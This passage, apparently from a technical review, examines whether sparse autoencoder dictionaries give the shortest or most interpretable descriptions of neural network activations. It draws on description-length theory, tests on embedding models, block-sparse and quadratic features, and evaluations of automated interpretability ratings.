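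No finite collection of texts can satisfy this condition if K is at least 2, because a finite set of codes always fits on finitely many lines through the origin. A set of features in which "bird" never occurs without "animal" cannot satisfy it either. The condition is an idealization, and the theorem that depends on it describes real networks only to the extent that they come close to satisfying it.

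The theorem compares A with any other well-behaved dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly, using M′ atoms in total and at most K′ at a time. Given K-richness:

- K′ is never smaller than K.
- If M′ = M and K′ = K, the two dictionaries are the same apart from the order of their atoms.
- If M′ is smaller than M, K′ is at least 2K.

So removing even one atom from the dictionary at least doubles the number of atoms that some input needs. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until she sees a tree on its own and needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the missing sidewalk.

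The proof first shows that, for any K original atoms, some K′ atoms of the rival dictionary can build every combination of them. Otherwise, finitely many lower-dimensional spaces would have to cover a K-dimensional one, which is impossible. K′ is therefore at least K. The proof then links each original atom to the rival atoms that build it. If K′ were below 2K, these links would let each original atom be paired with a different rival atom, so the rival dictionary could not be smaller. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions themselves and used AI to prove the final theorems, which they checked in the proof language Lean.

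A second theorem gives a stronger result for almost every choice of atom directions. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer atoms would need more than 300 active atoms on some inputs.

The first theorem doesn't cover the earlier example of five parts with ten forms each, where a dictionary of 100,000 combinations lowered L0 from 5 to 1, because that example had only 100,000 possible activations and so was not K-rich. Nor does it cover the case where the atom v_A + v_B works, since that atom reproduces both features exactly only if their strengths are equal. If strengths vary freely, merging atoms introduces errors, and an exact dictionary can't lower the maximum number of active atoms below K. Sparsity can then identify the right dictionary without any count of bits.

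### What a smaller dictionary recovers

Real SAEs have errors, and probably far fewer atoms than the network has features. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a "recovery principle" for dictionaries that are too small. Order the atoms by how often they are active, and let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active. For an SAE of size m, let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms after the m most common. The SAE recovers atom i whenever

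pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Recovery means that one of the SAE's directions is close to the atom's direction and is active on nearly the same inputs. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

This result assumes that the SAE uses the correct K and that its error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. It also assumes that each input activates exactly K atoms, with strengths that vary smoothly. For any two atoms, each must occur without the other reasonably often, because no method could separate two atoms that always occur together.

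The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a probability proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem guarantees only on the order of √m atoms. Quadrupling the SAE's size would only double this number, so the guaranteed fraction would shrink towards zero as the SAE grew. In simulations with known atoms, SAEs recovered many more than the theorem guarantees, and Peng and colleagues suspect that a stronger theorem is possible.

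### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that many atoms in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one, which conflicts with the usual picture of feature splitting. It also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the atoms that are common in both.

Peng and colleagues tested this on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, embedding models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers (3,072 for Gemini and 4,096 for Nemotron). They used about 90 million texts to train TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms. They counted two atoms as a match if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Each atom could have only one match.

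About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger SAEs. The share was lower at some other sizes:

| Atoms in the SAE | Matched in every larger SAE, Gemini | Matched in every larger SAE, Nemotron | Matched in a second training run of the same size, Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

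Chance can't explain these matches if the directions are spread evenly, because the cosine between two random directions in 3,072 dimensions is typically about 0.02. But the last column shows that nearly half of the atoms in the 32,768-atom Gemini SAE had no match in another SAE of the same size, trained on the same texts with a different random seed. On this view, the unmatched atoms could reflect rare features that neither run recovered reliably, though other explanations are possible.

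The theory also predicts which atoms should persist, which is a more specific test. Peng and colleagues compared randomly chosen pairs of one persistent and one non-persistent atom. In the three largest SAEs that had a larger one to compare with, the persistent atom was active more often in about 80% to 92% of pairs. The association was weaker in the smallest SAEs.

To test whether SAEs learn the same atoms from different data, they trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five collections of texts. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched across pairs of collections. For principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, at most 15% of the components matched, with a median of 1%. Some of the collections overlap, which may raise the higher figures. Principal components are also an easy baseline, because components with similar variances can rotate into one another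 after a small change in the data. Still, the comparison shows that similar texts do not automatically produce similar dictionaries.

Peng and colleagues also compared which texts activated each atom in the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs. About 11,000 of the 131,072 atoms matched at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 at 0.5. The shared atoms included one for mechanical bearings and one for trade tariffs. If these are real features, their sparsity may come partly from the subjects people write about rather than from anything peculiar to one network, since few texts mention bearings.

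### Broad features that disappear and return

The recovery principle also has a version for hierarchies, in which a child feature such as "dog" is never active without its parent, "pet". Peng and colleagues consider what happens as an SAE uses more atoms for this family. With one atom, it learns a mixture that is active for every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no atom is active for every pet. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. The parent should therefore disappear in medium-sized SAEs and return in large ones.

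They found examples of this with the first letters of words. In the SAE of size 512, the best Gemini atom for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of the "ab" words. The figure was 24% at size 2,048 and 95% at size 131,072. They also tested how well single atoms identified places and species, and the two largest SAEs had the best average performance at every level of the hierarchies.

However, the larger SAEs were also allowed more active atoms, with a limit of 128 in the two largest and 32 in the four smallest. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit to 128 in the smaller ones too, the parent no longer disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on L0. This fits the contingent view, on which the right number of active atoms is whatever the network uses and a lower number is a mistake. It gives less support to the prediction that a larger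 dictionary alone brings lost parents back.

The recovery principle assumes the correct K, which remains unknown for both models. When Peng and colleagues replaced those SAEs with ones allowed 128 active atoms, persistence at size 4,096 fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. The percentage therefore depends on the choice of K, although most of the matches do not. The tests cover only embeddings of whole texts, and Peng and colleagues name the activations inside language models as a natural next step. They also did not test untrained networks, which could show whether the stable atoms depend on training.

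Every SAE in the tests had a fixed limit on its number of active atoms. Sparse dictionaries of different sizes agreed on many directions, as we would expect if the network has sparse atomic features. But this agreement doesn't show that the features are sparse, because the limit ruled out dense codes even where they might have described the activations better.

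## Is the shortest description of activations always a sparse one?

Sparse codes are short under a particular scheme, in which the sender lists each active atom and its strength. Other schemes can make other kinds of code short.

### A redundant code that takes few bits

In *Developing Population Codes By Minimizing Description Length*, Zemel and Hinton (1993) trained autoencoders to minimise description length and got highly redundant codes. They wanted a population code, in which many units with overlapping ranges represent a quantity together, as neurons do in some parts of the brain. Their description length counted the bits for the code and the reconstruction error, but not for the network's weights.

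Each hidden unit in their network has a position in an imagined space with few dimensions, in addition to its ordinary weights. If the inputs are pictures of a shape, one dimension might stand for the shape's size and another for its orientation. Training pushes the units' activities to form a standard Gaussian bump in this space. The sender can then describe all the activities by transmitting the bump's centre, because the receiver knows its shape and can work out how active each unit is. If the bump is imperfect, the sender also transmits the deviations.

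For each input, training minimises

Σ(h − ĥ)²/2V_B + Σ(x − x̂)²/2V_R,

where h is a hidden unit's actual activity, ĥ is its activity under the best-fitting bump, and x and x̂ are the input and its reconstruction. V_B and V_R are fixed variances that set the weights of the two kinds of error.

In the first experiment, 100 hidden units learned to encode 8 × 8 pictures, each with one simple shape at a random position. Each unit came to respond to shapes near one particular position, and together the units covered all positions. At 7 bits per number, sending the 100 activities separately would take 700 bits. Sending the two coordinates of the bump of activity takes 14 bits, plus the bits for any deviations from it. L0 is 100 for every picture because the formula for the activities never gives exactly zero, although units far from the bump have activities near zero.

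Zemel and Hinton had to set the number of dimensions in the imagined space by hand. They proposed adding the bits for the bump's position to the total, so that training would drop unneeded dimensions.

If the sender instead transmits each unit's activity separately, the same principle favours statistically independent units, as in the feature-splitting example. Hinton and Zemel trained codes of this kind, known as factorial codes, in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length, and Helmholtz Free Energy* (1994). The score that Ayonrinde and colleagues use also codes each atom separately, so it would give a population code a long description. Codes can therefore be ranked by description length only after a coding scheme has been chosen.

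### Sparse and dense codes at the same error

The GPT-2 comparison, 1,405 bits for the SAE and 5,376 for the raw activation, did not allow the dense code the SAE's 7% error. The rate-distortion formula, ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits per number, shows how much shorter a dense code with that error could be. If all 768 entries have the same variance, and the tolerated error δ is 7% of it, the activation takes

768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1,473 bits.

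This figure is a new calculation, not one that Ayonrinde and colleagues give. It is based on the 93% of the variance that their SAE reproduces, and it reduces the SAE's advantage from a factor of almost four to about 5%. The SAE uses 65 atoms per token, and its code would be the longer of the two if it used more than 68.

Both numbers are rough. The 1,473 bits are an idealised limit, which a sender can approach only by encoding many activations together. A sender who rounds each entry separately needs up to about a quarter of a bit more per entry, or up to roughly 1,670 bits in all. The 1,405 bits are an upper bound, and numbering the possible sets of active atoms lowers it to about 1,100. With that scheme, the sparse code stays below 1,473 bits for up to about 89 active atoms.

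The comparison so far favours the sparse code, but real activations rarely have equal variance in all directions, and uneven variance makes the dense code shorter. Suppose a quarter of the dimensions hold 90% of the variance. The sender uses more bits for those dimensions and fewer for the rest, and the limit falls to about 813 bits, well below the length of the sparse code. If the high-variance dimensions don't match single entries of the activation, the sender first has to rotate it, and the receiver needs a 768 × 768 matrix to undo the rotation. That matrix is about 3% of the size of the SAE's dictionary.

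A measurement on the same GPT-2 layer would settle the question. A researcher would compute the variance of the activations along each principal direction, which gives the dense limit at 7% error, and compare that limit with the entropy of the SAE's rounded codes at the same total error. Ideally she would also run both reconstructions through the rest of GPT-2, because reconstructions with equal squared error can change its predictions by different amounts.

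The measurement would also show whether the SAE has found any sparse structure. Gaussian data are the hardest to compress of all data with the same variances and correlations, so a code that takes fewer bits than the Gaussian limit must use some further regularity, which could be sparsity. A sparse code that only matches the limit is no evidence of sparse structure. *The Rate-Distortion Function and Excess-Distortion Exponent of Sparse Regression Codes* (2014) proves that, for Gaussian data, which have no sparse structure, sums of a small share of a matrix's columns can be as short a description as any, whatever error the receiver tolerates. The proof assumes the sender searches all possible sums for the best one, which isn't feasible in practice.

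If the data really are sparse, the saving can be large. *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences* (2009) studies sequences in which each entry is nonzero with probability p and then follows a Gaussian distribution. A sender can first report which entries are nonzero, at H(p) bits per entry, and then encode their values. The paper's bounds show that no scheme does much better than this when nonzero entries are rare and the tolerated error is small. With a 7% error, this scheme and a dense Gaussian code compare as follows:

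| Share of entries that are nonzero | Sparse scheme, bits per entry | Dense scheme, bits per entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.92 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 1.92 |
| 30% | 1.46 | 1.92 |
| 50% | 1.96 | 1.92 |

In this example, which has only as many possible terms as dimensions, the dense code becomes shorter than the sparse one when about half of the entries are nonzero. An SAE has many more atoms than dimensions, so its code stops being shorter than the dense one at a far lower share of active atoms.

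### Features that follow a curve

A code with one direction per atom can also be wasteful when a feature varies continuously. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and a six-dimensional subspace captures 95% of their variance.

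A sparse dictionary with 10 million atoms uses ten of them to cover this curve. Each is active over a range of counts, and two or three neighbouring atoms are active at a time. This is much like a population code, and the position along the curve corresponds to the centre of Zemel and Hinton's bump.

Suppose each coefficient takes 7 bits and the receiver already knows that the activation contains a character count. If two neighbouring atoms are active, the sender must specify which of nine pairs they are and the strength of each, which takes about 3 + 14 = 17 bits. Sending six coordinates in the subspace takes 42 bits. Sending the count itself takes only log₂ 150, or about 7 bits, but the sender must also transmit a description of the curve once.

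The shortest of these messages describes the count as one curved feature. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces and interactions that a dictionary introduces a "complexity tax" on the interpretation. But they also found that working with the curve directly takes a lot of researchers' time and is straightforward only for a known variable such as a count.

They also describe the subspace for the count as densely active, as one would expect, since every token has some position in its line. A short description of these activations would therefore include at least one feature that is almost always on. The sender loses little by including it, because a feature that is always on needs no label.

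### Blocks of directions

A researcher who doesn't know the curves in advance can still let a dictionary use several directions for one feature. Fel and colleagues do this with block-sparse featurizers, which divide the dictionary into G blocks of b directions each. For every activation, the encoder keeps a few blocks, typically the k with the largest coefficients overall, and sets the others to zero. Within an active block, all b coefficients can be nonzero. With b = 1, the method is an ordinary SAE, except that coefficients can be negative.

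The assumption behind this design is that an activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional curved surfaces, or manifolds. Fel and colleagues derive the matching penalty in the same way as the penalties for single atoms. Suppose each block is on with probability π, and that its coefficients then lie anywhere in a b-dimensional ball of radius R with equal probability. If D contains the blocks' directions and the noise has variance σ², the most probable code minimises

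½‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² ln[(1 − π)/π × volume of the ball].

The volume scales as R^b, so if R is large, a block with more dimensions has to remove more error to be worth switching on. The penalty doesn't depend on how many coefficients inside an active block are nonzero.

Fel and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data made from known manifolds. The best-matching block reproduced between 93% and 97% of the variance of a manifold's contribution, depending on the design. For an ordinary TopK SAE, the figure was about 53%.

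They then decided how much error to allow for DINOv3, an image model, by testing how useful its activations remained as error increased. They rounded the activations more and more coarsely and passed them to fixed probes for three tasks. Performance on image classification and segmentation (labelling each part of a picture) barely fell until the activations kept only about 80% of their variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. Reasonable tolerances are therefore 20% error for classification and segmentation and 10% for depth estimation.

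In symbols, their four-part description length for a tolerance δ is

log₂ (G choose k) + bits for the coefficients + bits for the residual + (bits for the dictionary)/N.

If a block code has 8,192 blocks of three directions each and 16 blocks are active, identifying the active blocks takes about 164 bits (the first term, or support term). An SAE with the same total of 24,576 directions, 48 of them active, would need about 497 bits to identify the active directions. The block code saves about 333 bits because the receiver knows in advance which directions go together, but the sender must choose whole blocks rather than any 48 directions.

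Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries, 96 for each of three designs, varying G from 4,096 to 32,768, k from 8 to 64 and b from 1 to 32. Reconstruction always improved when any of these increased, so the best block size could not be chosen by accuracy alone. It could be chosen by description length, because larger blocks leave a smaller residual but need more coefficients.

The clearest result comes from the Grassmannian design, in which the directions within a block are perpendicular and have length one. At 20% error, the description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and the best size fell somewhat as the dictionary got wider. Blocks took fewer bits than single directions at every width and every number of active blocks.

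The other designs gave less clear results. The Vanilla design learns its encoder and decoder separately, and its best block size was between 1 and 3, so in some settings blocks gave no advantage over single directions. The Group Lasso design, which uses a penalty instead of a fixed number of active blocks, tolerated the largest blocks but left more bits in the residual. Fel and colleagues warn that the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, so they trust only the direction of the effect, not any particular value of b.

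Stable rank also suggests small blocks. For a block of b dimensions, it ranges from 1, if the block effectively uses only one direction, to b, if it uses all of them evenly. The average levelled off between two and four, even in blocks of 16 dimensions, and Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv3's features are roughly three-dimensional on average. But they also report the effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions. In the Vanilla and Grassmannian designs, this was about 60% to 66% of the available dimensions at b = 16, or roughly ten. So these blocks have a few strong directions and many weaker ones, and "three-dimensional" describes only the strong ones.

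### Checking the score

The support figures of 164 and 497 bits compare dictionaries with equal numbers of directions and coefficients. The sweep instead holds G and k fixed along each curve while b changes, so a code with blocks of three has three times as many directions and coefficients as the SAE it is compared with. The support term is the same for both, so the advantage of blocks on these curves comes from the smaller residual, not from shorter support labels. Comparing the best SAE anywhere in the sweep with the best block code would be a stricter test.

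The number of bits counted for the residual also depends on the estimator. Fel and colleagues use ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) instead of the standard ½ log₂(σ²/δ), which is cut off at zero bits. Their formula changes smoothly and makes the best block size more stable as δ varies. The two formulas nearly agree when σ² is much larger than δ, but they differ for a good dictionary, whose residual has a σ² close to δ or below it.

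Suppose the residual has a variance of exactly δ in each of 768 dimensions. The standard formula assigns it no bits, because the reconstruction is already good enough, while the smooth formula assigns it 384. If a larger block size halves the variance of the residual, the smooth formula gives 225 bits. This saves 159 bits, nearly as many as the whole support term in the example above, for accuracy that the task does not need. The smooth formula also adds bits for weak directions inside a block, which counts against large blocks, so its net effect is hard to predict. Recomputing the scores with the standard formula would show what that effect is.

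The lengths of the dictionary's directions may also explain part of the Vanilla result. In that design, the squared lengths of a block's directions can add up to at most 1, so each direction in a block of three has a length of about 0.58. The coefficients have to be larger to compensate, which adds about 0.8 bits to each one, or 38 bits for 48 coefficients. The published formula doesn't correct for this. Fel and colleagues instead suggest that the Vanilla dictionary can already spread a feature's structure over several atoms.

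The formula for the coefficients works against blocks in a different way, because it treats the points within a block as a Gaussian cloud. If the points lie on a curve, a sender who knows the curve needs fewer bits. Fel and colleagues found a block like this in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier researchers had found many separate neurons and SAE atoms for curved lines at different angles, but this one block of 16 dimensions covers all the angles. About 89% of its variance lies in three patterns that repeat once, twice and three times over a full turn. Each pattern takes two dimensions, so the block uses six dimensions to represent one angle. A control with random noise of matching strength had almost no variance in the second and third patterns, so they are not an artefact of the method.

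The sweep also lacks a dense code for comparison, although the score could be used to compute one. If no block is active, the whole activation is residual, and its description is the Gaussian code from the GPT-2 calculation. At 20% error this takes at most 768 × ½ log₂ 5, or about 892 bits, and fewer if the variance is uneven. A block dictionary that needs more bits than the Gaussian code has not compressed the activations.

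These results count against giving each unit only one direction, but not against keeping few units active, since even the densest setting has only 64 of 4,096 blocks active. Fel and colleagues set that limit when they designed the sweep, so their results can't show that codes with few active blocks are shorter than dense ones. They also suspect that applying block sparsity directly to language or video would be a mismatch, much as single directions are for manifolds.

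### Blocks that training fails to find

Training may never reach the shortest block code. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian design on artificial data with 128 features, half of them straight lines and half curved. On average, the best-matching block reproduced 77% of the variance of a feature's contribution, compared with 36% for single SAE atoms. But even with exactly as many blocks as features, some curved features were split between two blocks, each covering different directions of the same curve.

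Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that two blocks start to learn the same feature early in training and then specialise in different parts of it. After that, the error rises if either block stops representing its part. A new selection rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

Blocks can also be too large. In the same experiments, a three-dimensional block sometimes combined up to three unrelated straight features. A short code would give each feature a block of the right size, so Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions. They calculated that the best assignment of features to blocks would reach a lower error than blocks of equal size, but training didn't find it under any of the rules they tried. One rule, which they call an "MDL score", chooses the active blocks by their strength minus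 a penalty proportional to their size, but it doesn't count bits.

*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) uses labels to address the same problem. Grouping directions does not ensure that the information about one object ends up in one group, so GGF uses outlines of labelled objects to set the starting directions and guide training. Language models judged that 93% of pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same group shared a specific meaning, such as a type of object or a material. This compares with 68% for a block featurizer trained on the same labels without these starting directions or the adaptive weighting of the training goals. The labels add information that isn't in the activations, so the improvement doesn't come from a search for shorter descriptions.

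### Counting the complexity of the features

If features can be curves and surfaces, a researcher can make a code look simple by making its features complicated. With flexible enough features, one active unit could represent almost anything. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that researchers must measure the complexity of the learned features as well as the codes. Description length is a natural measure, but only for features whose length is well defined without reference to the data. The paper proposes polynomials, because a finite list of coefficients describes each one completely.

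Their bilinear autoencoders use quadratic features. Instead of measuring how far an activation x extends along one direction, a feature computes

z = xᵀWx,

where W is a symmetric matrix. The simplest such feature is the squared projection onto one direction. Adding the squared projections onto two perpendicular directions gives the squared distance from the origin in a plane, which is the same everywhere on a circle around the origin. One feature can therefore detect a whole circle that an SAE would cover with several atoms. However, its value doesn't say where on the circle the activation lies, so the receiver needs other features to find out. The autoencoder also reconstructs the products of pairs of entries in x rather than x itself. These products are the same for x and −x, so the receiver would need one more bit for the sign.

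A direction in 768 dimensions takes 768 numbers to describe, while an unrestricted quadratic feature, which is a symmetric matrix, takes 295,296. Spread over 300 million tokens, the GPT-2 dictionary added about 0.9 bits per token to the description length. The same number of unrestricted quadratic features would add about 350 bits per token, a quarter of the length of the SAE's code. Features that each combine three directions would add less than 3 bits. Leaving the dictionary out of the description length is therefore safe for directions and small blocks, but not for richer kinds of features.

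Dooms and colleagues compared three kinds of feature on the language model Qwen 3.5 (0.8B). Atomic features use one direction each, composite features mix a few directions from a shared pool, and quadratic features have no such restriction. In every layer they tested, quadratic features had the lowest reconstruction error and atomic features had the highest. In layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite features well, and many needed only one. The quadratic features mostly had high rank, so low-dimensional features were uncommon unless the design required them.

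These results were not converted into bits. A ranking by bits could differ from the ranking by error, because the most accurate version also has by far the longest features. The results do show that many directions can serve one unit, but a full count of bits would have to weigh the lower error against the additional numbers.

The choice of units also remained unstable. Individual features agreed by 15% to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, while the spaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues take this as a reason to focus less on which decomposition is true and more on which one people can interpret at a competitive error.

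## Is a short description one that people can use?

A description can be shorter and more accurate than a sparse code and still be useless to a reader. For example, a sender could transmit GPT-2's activations on some text by sending the text and a copy of GPT-2. The receiver would then run the text through the network and get every activation exactly.

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the text takes at most log₂ 50,257, or 15.6 bits, per token. The GPT-2 SAE's code takes 1,405 bits per token and loses 7% of the variance. The network is larger than the SAE's dictionary, but the sender transmits either one only once. At 16 bits per number, GPT-2's 124 million weights take about 1.99 billion bits, and the dictionary's 19.2 million entries take 0.31 billion. The text saves 1,389 bits per token, which offsets the network's larger size after about 1.2 million tokens. Over 300 million tokens,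 the text and network together take an average of about 22 bits per token, while the SAE's code and dictionary take 1,406.

Yet the text and the network don't explain GPT-2's activations, because anyone who asks what the activations mean already has both. Counting the decoder's size ruled out the memorising dictionary, but it doesn't rule out this description, because the network stays the same size however much text the sender adds.

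This argument is new, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a related danger, "input inversion", in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their system turns an activation into ordinary text, and a second network rebuilds the activation from that text. The system could score well by repeating, word for word, the input that produced the activation. They make full repetition impossible by limiting the text to fewer than 500 tokens and training on inputs longer than that limit.

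### Restricting the decoder

Ayonrinde and colleagues address the limiting case by looking for the shortest description only among SAEs, which they write are "not intended to simply give compressed explanations". They also require the parts of a description to be independently additive, so that people can understand each part without the others. GPT-2 fails this requirement as a decoder because its layers combine tokens in nonlinear ways. For example, the activation for "dog" in "hot dog" is not the sum of a "hot" part and a "dog" part.

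According to this reply, the number of bits is a proxy for quality among descriptions that already have a readable form. The reply is sound, but it gives brevity a smaller role, because the restriction on the decoder removes the useless description and brevity only ranks the rest. Even with a linear decoder, people may not be able to interpret the atoms.

Ayonrinde and colleagues hope that description length can make SAE evaluation depend less on subjective and expensive ratings. This would work only if dictionaries that give shorter codes also have more readable atoms, at least among dictionaries with linear decoders and equal error.

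### The price of separating concepts

Mencattini and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt this. In symbols, their measure of polysemanticity is

P = the average over all atoms of (1 − c²),

where c is the cosine of the angle between an atom and the nearest true concept. They then define R\*(D₀, P₀) as the lowest average L0 that any SAE can reach with an error of at most D₀ and a polysemanticity of at most P₀.

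Their most general theorem is that tightening the limit P₀ can never lower R\*. Every SAE that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, so the best SAE under the strict limit can't beat the best under the looser one. The same argument applies to any extra requirement, so the theorem shows only that separating concepts never allows a lower L0, not that it requires a higher one.

To calculate a price, they use a toy model. Its concepts are perpendicular directions of length one, and each concept is either absent or present at full strength. The SAE has no bias terms, and its atoms are plain sums of concepts. For a monosemantic SAE whose encoder and decoder use the same directions,

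D + R = the expected number of concepts present,

where D is the average squared error and R is the average L0. The reason is simple: each concept that is present either has an active atom, which adds 1 to R, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to D.

In the earlier splitting example, A and B are each present on 10% of tokens and occur together on 8%, so R and D add up to 0.20 for any monosemantic dictionary. They add up to 0.12 for a single mixed atom that is active only when both are present. A monosemantic dictionary needs both of its atoms to get its error as low as the mixed atom's, and its L0 is then 0.20, which is 2.5 times the mixed atom's 0.08.

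Whether a monosemantic dictionary gives the lowest error depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose there are three concepts, i, j and k, but only two atoms, and the best monosemantic dictionary represents j and k. Replacing the atom for j with one for i and j together lowers the error if j occurs with i more often than without it. Mencattini and colleagues stress that this condition concerns joint occurrence, not correlation. For example, three independent concepts satisfy it if each is present 60% of the time. But concepts are rare in a sparse code, and a rare concept that accompanies more than half of another's occurrences is strongly correlated with it, so the distinction makes little difference there.

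They also trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, varying the number of active atoms from one to eight and the strength of a penalty on mixed atoms. Less mixing meant more error at the same L0, or a higher L0 at the same error. Twenty directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the trade-off does not depend on the concepts being perpendicular.

### The same price in bits

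The one-step proof works for any measure of length, including bits, but how much longer the description gets depends on the measure. In the splitting example, replacing the three exclusive atoms with two separate ones raises L0 by 67%. It raises the number of bits by 37% if the sender encodes each atom separately, and not at all if she encodes them jointly.

With joint coding, separating the concepts takes no extra bits anywhere in the toy model. Every reconstruction in the model is a sum of some set of concepts, so a dictionary with one atom per concept can produce the same reconstructions as any mixed dictionary, provided that its encoder may leave an atom off even when the concept is present. A joint code only has to specify which reconstruction to build, so it takes no more bits with separate atoms than with mixed ones. Mencattini and colleagues calculate extra bits for separate atoms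 because they count every active atom in full, even when another active atom has already made it likely.

Joint coding also has drawbacks. A dictionary with one atom per concept may have to be wider than a mixed one, and the receiver needs to know which atoms tend to occur together. A person who reads the atoms one at a time gets no benefit from a code that only makes sense when decoded as a whole. For her, the relevant description length is the one with atoms coded separately, and a mixed dictionary still makes that shorter when concepts usually occur together.

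### Ratings of sparse and dense codes

Real networks have no list of true concepts to compare against, so researchers rate the atoms instead. In the usual automated procedure, a language model reads passages that activate an atom and writes a description of it. The model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the atom, and the atom's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

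In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with L0 between 20 and 1,000, and scored them on eight measures. A lower L0 often improved the automated ratings, but a higher L0 gave better reconstruction and less absorption, a fault in which a broad atom stays off in some cases because a narrower atom covers them. They consider an L0 of 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise.

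In smaller comparisons, too, ordinary SAEs became less readable as more atoms were active, but some other designs did not. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), the average rating of TopK atoms fell from above 4.0 at an L0 of 48 to about 3.7 at 72, while crosscoders, another kind of sparse dictionary, stayed at about 3.9 throughout. GPT-4o gave these ratings, which were usually within two points of human ratings in a check on 100 atoms. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports that TopK SAEs were less interpretable at an L0 of 128 than at 32, while an SAE trained to reconstruct well at every level up to 128 scored almost the same at both.

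*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines several SAEs, each sparse, into one large dictionary, and concludes that the ensemble's total L0 is not a reliable proxy for interpretability. If L0 alone determined how readable atoms are, the alternative designs should have lost as much readability as ordinary SAEs did. A tight limit on L0 seems to be one way to train readable atoms, but not the only one.

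Mencattini and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the SAEBench scores. If one SAE has fewer active atoms and less error than another, they expect that it does so by mixing concepts, so a good metric should rate it as more polysemantic. They checked how often nine SAEBench metrics put such pairs in the wrong order. The error rate would be zero for a perfect metric and one half for a random one.

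| Metric | Wrong order, TopK SAEs | Wrong order, ReLU SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated ratings | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge) | 76% | 79% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

No metric clearly passes, and the automated ratings do worst. They nearly always favour the SAE that is both sparser and more accurate.

However, this test requires more than the theorem proves. The theorem concerns the least mixing possible within given limits on L0 and error, and that minimum moves in the predicted direction for any metric, even a meaningless one. Two particular SAEs can still fall in the opposite order from the one predicted because one is wider or better trained. The result could therefore mean that the ratings are bad, or that trained SAEs are far from the optimal ones the theory describes. Mencattini and colleagues present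 it as evidence of a mismatch, not as a measurement of interpretability.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) gives stronger reasons to be careful with the ratings. It tests whether an atom becomes active on new passages that match its description. Eight of the atoms it studied had ratings above 0.9 but never became active on such passages, though the way the passages began may explain three of these failures. Some atoms rated 0.6 or below responded reliably, and these tended to look interpretable on inspection.

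### The atoms that readers meet most often

An average over all atoms can also mislead, because a few atoms supply a disproportionate share of the activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each atom's dominance, or average share of the total activation in a code, in more than 600 SAEs. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active atoms supplied 7.8% of the total.

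The test was harder than the usual one. A language model was given an atom's description and three passages, and had to rank the passages by how strongly they activate the atom. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The rankings were correct 61.8% of the time on average for the most dominant quarter of atoms, and 64.1% for the rest. This gap is small, and two of the seven designs showed no significant gap, but one would hope for the dominant atoms to score higher. In GPT-2 SAEs, a lower L0 went with greater dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design. Pushing L0 down may therefore give more weight to atoms that are slightly harder to interpret.

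Zhang and Wang treat having few active atoms as a separate requirement from monosemanticity. In their view, sparsity makes a code manageable but doesn't make its atoms clear.

They also found dominant atoms that nearly duplicate one another. In an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, one atom is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first is active on 316 tokens, the second on 57, and both on only 7, but adding either one has much the same effect on the model's output. As with the earlier atoms for the letter P, such duplicates affect the bit count but barely affect L0.

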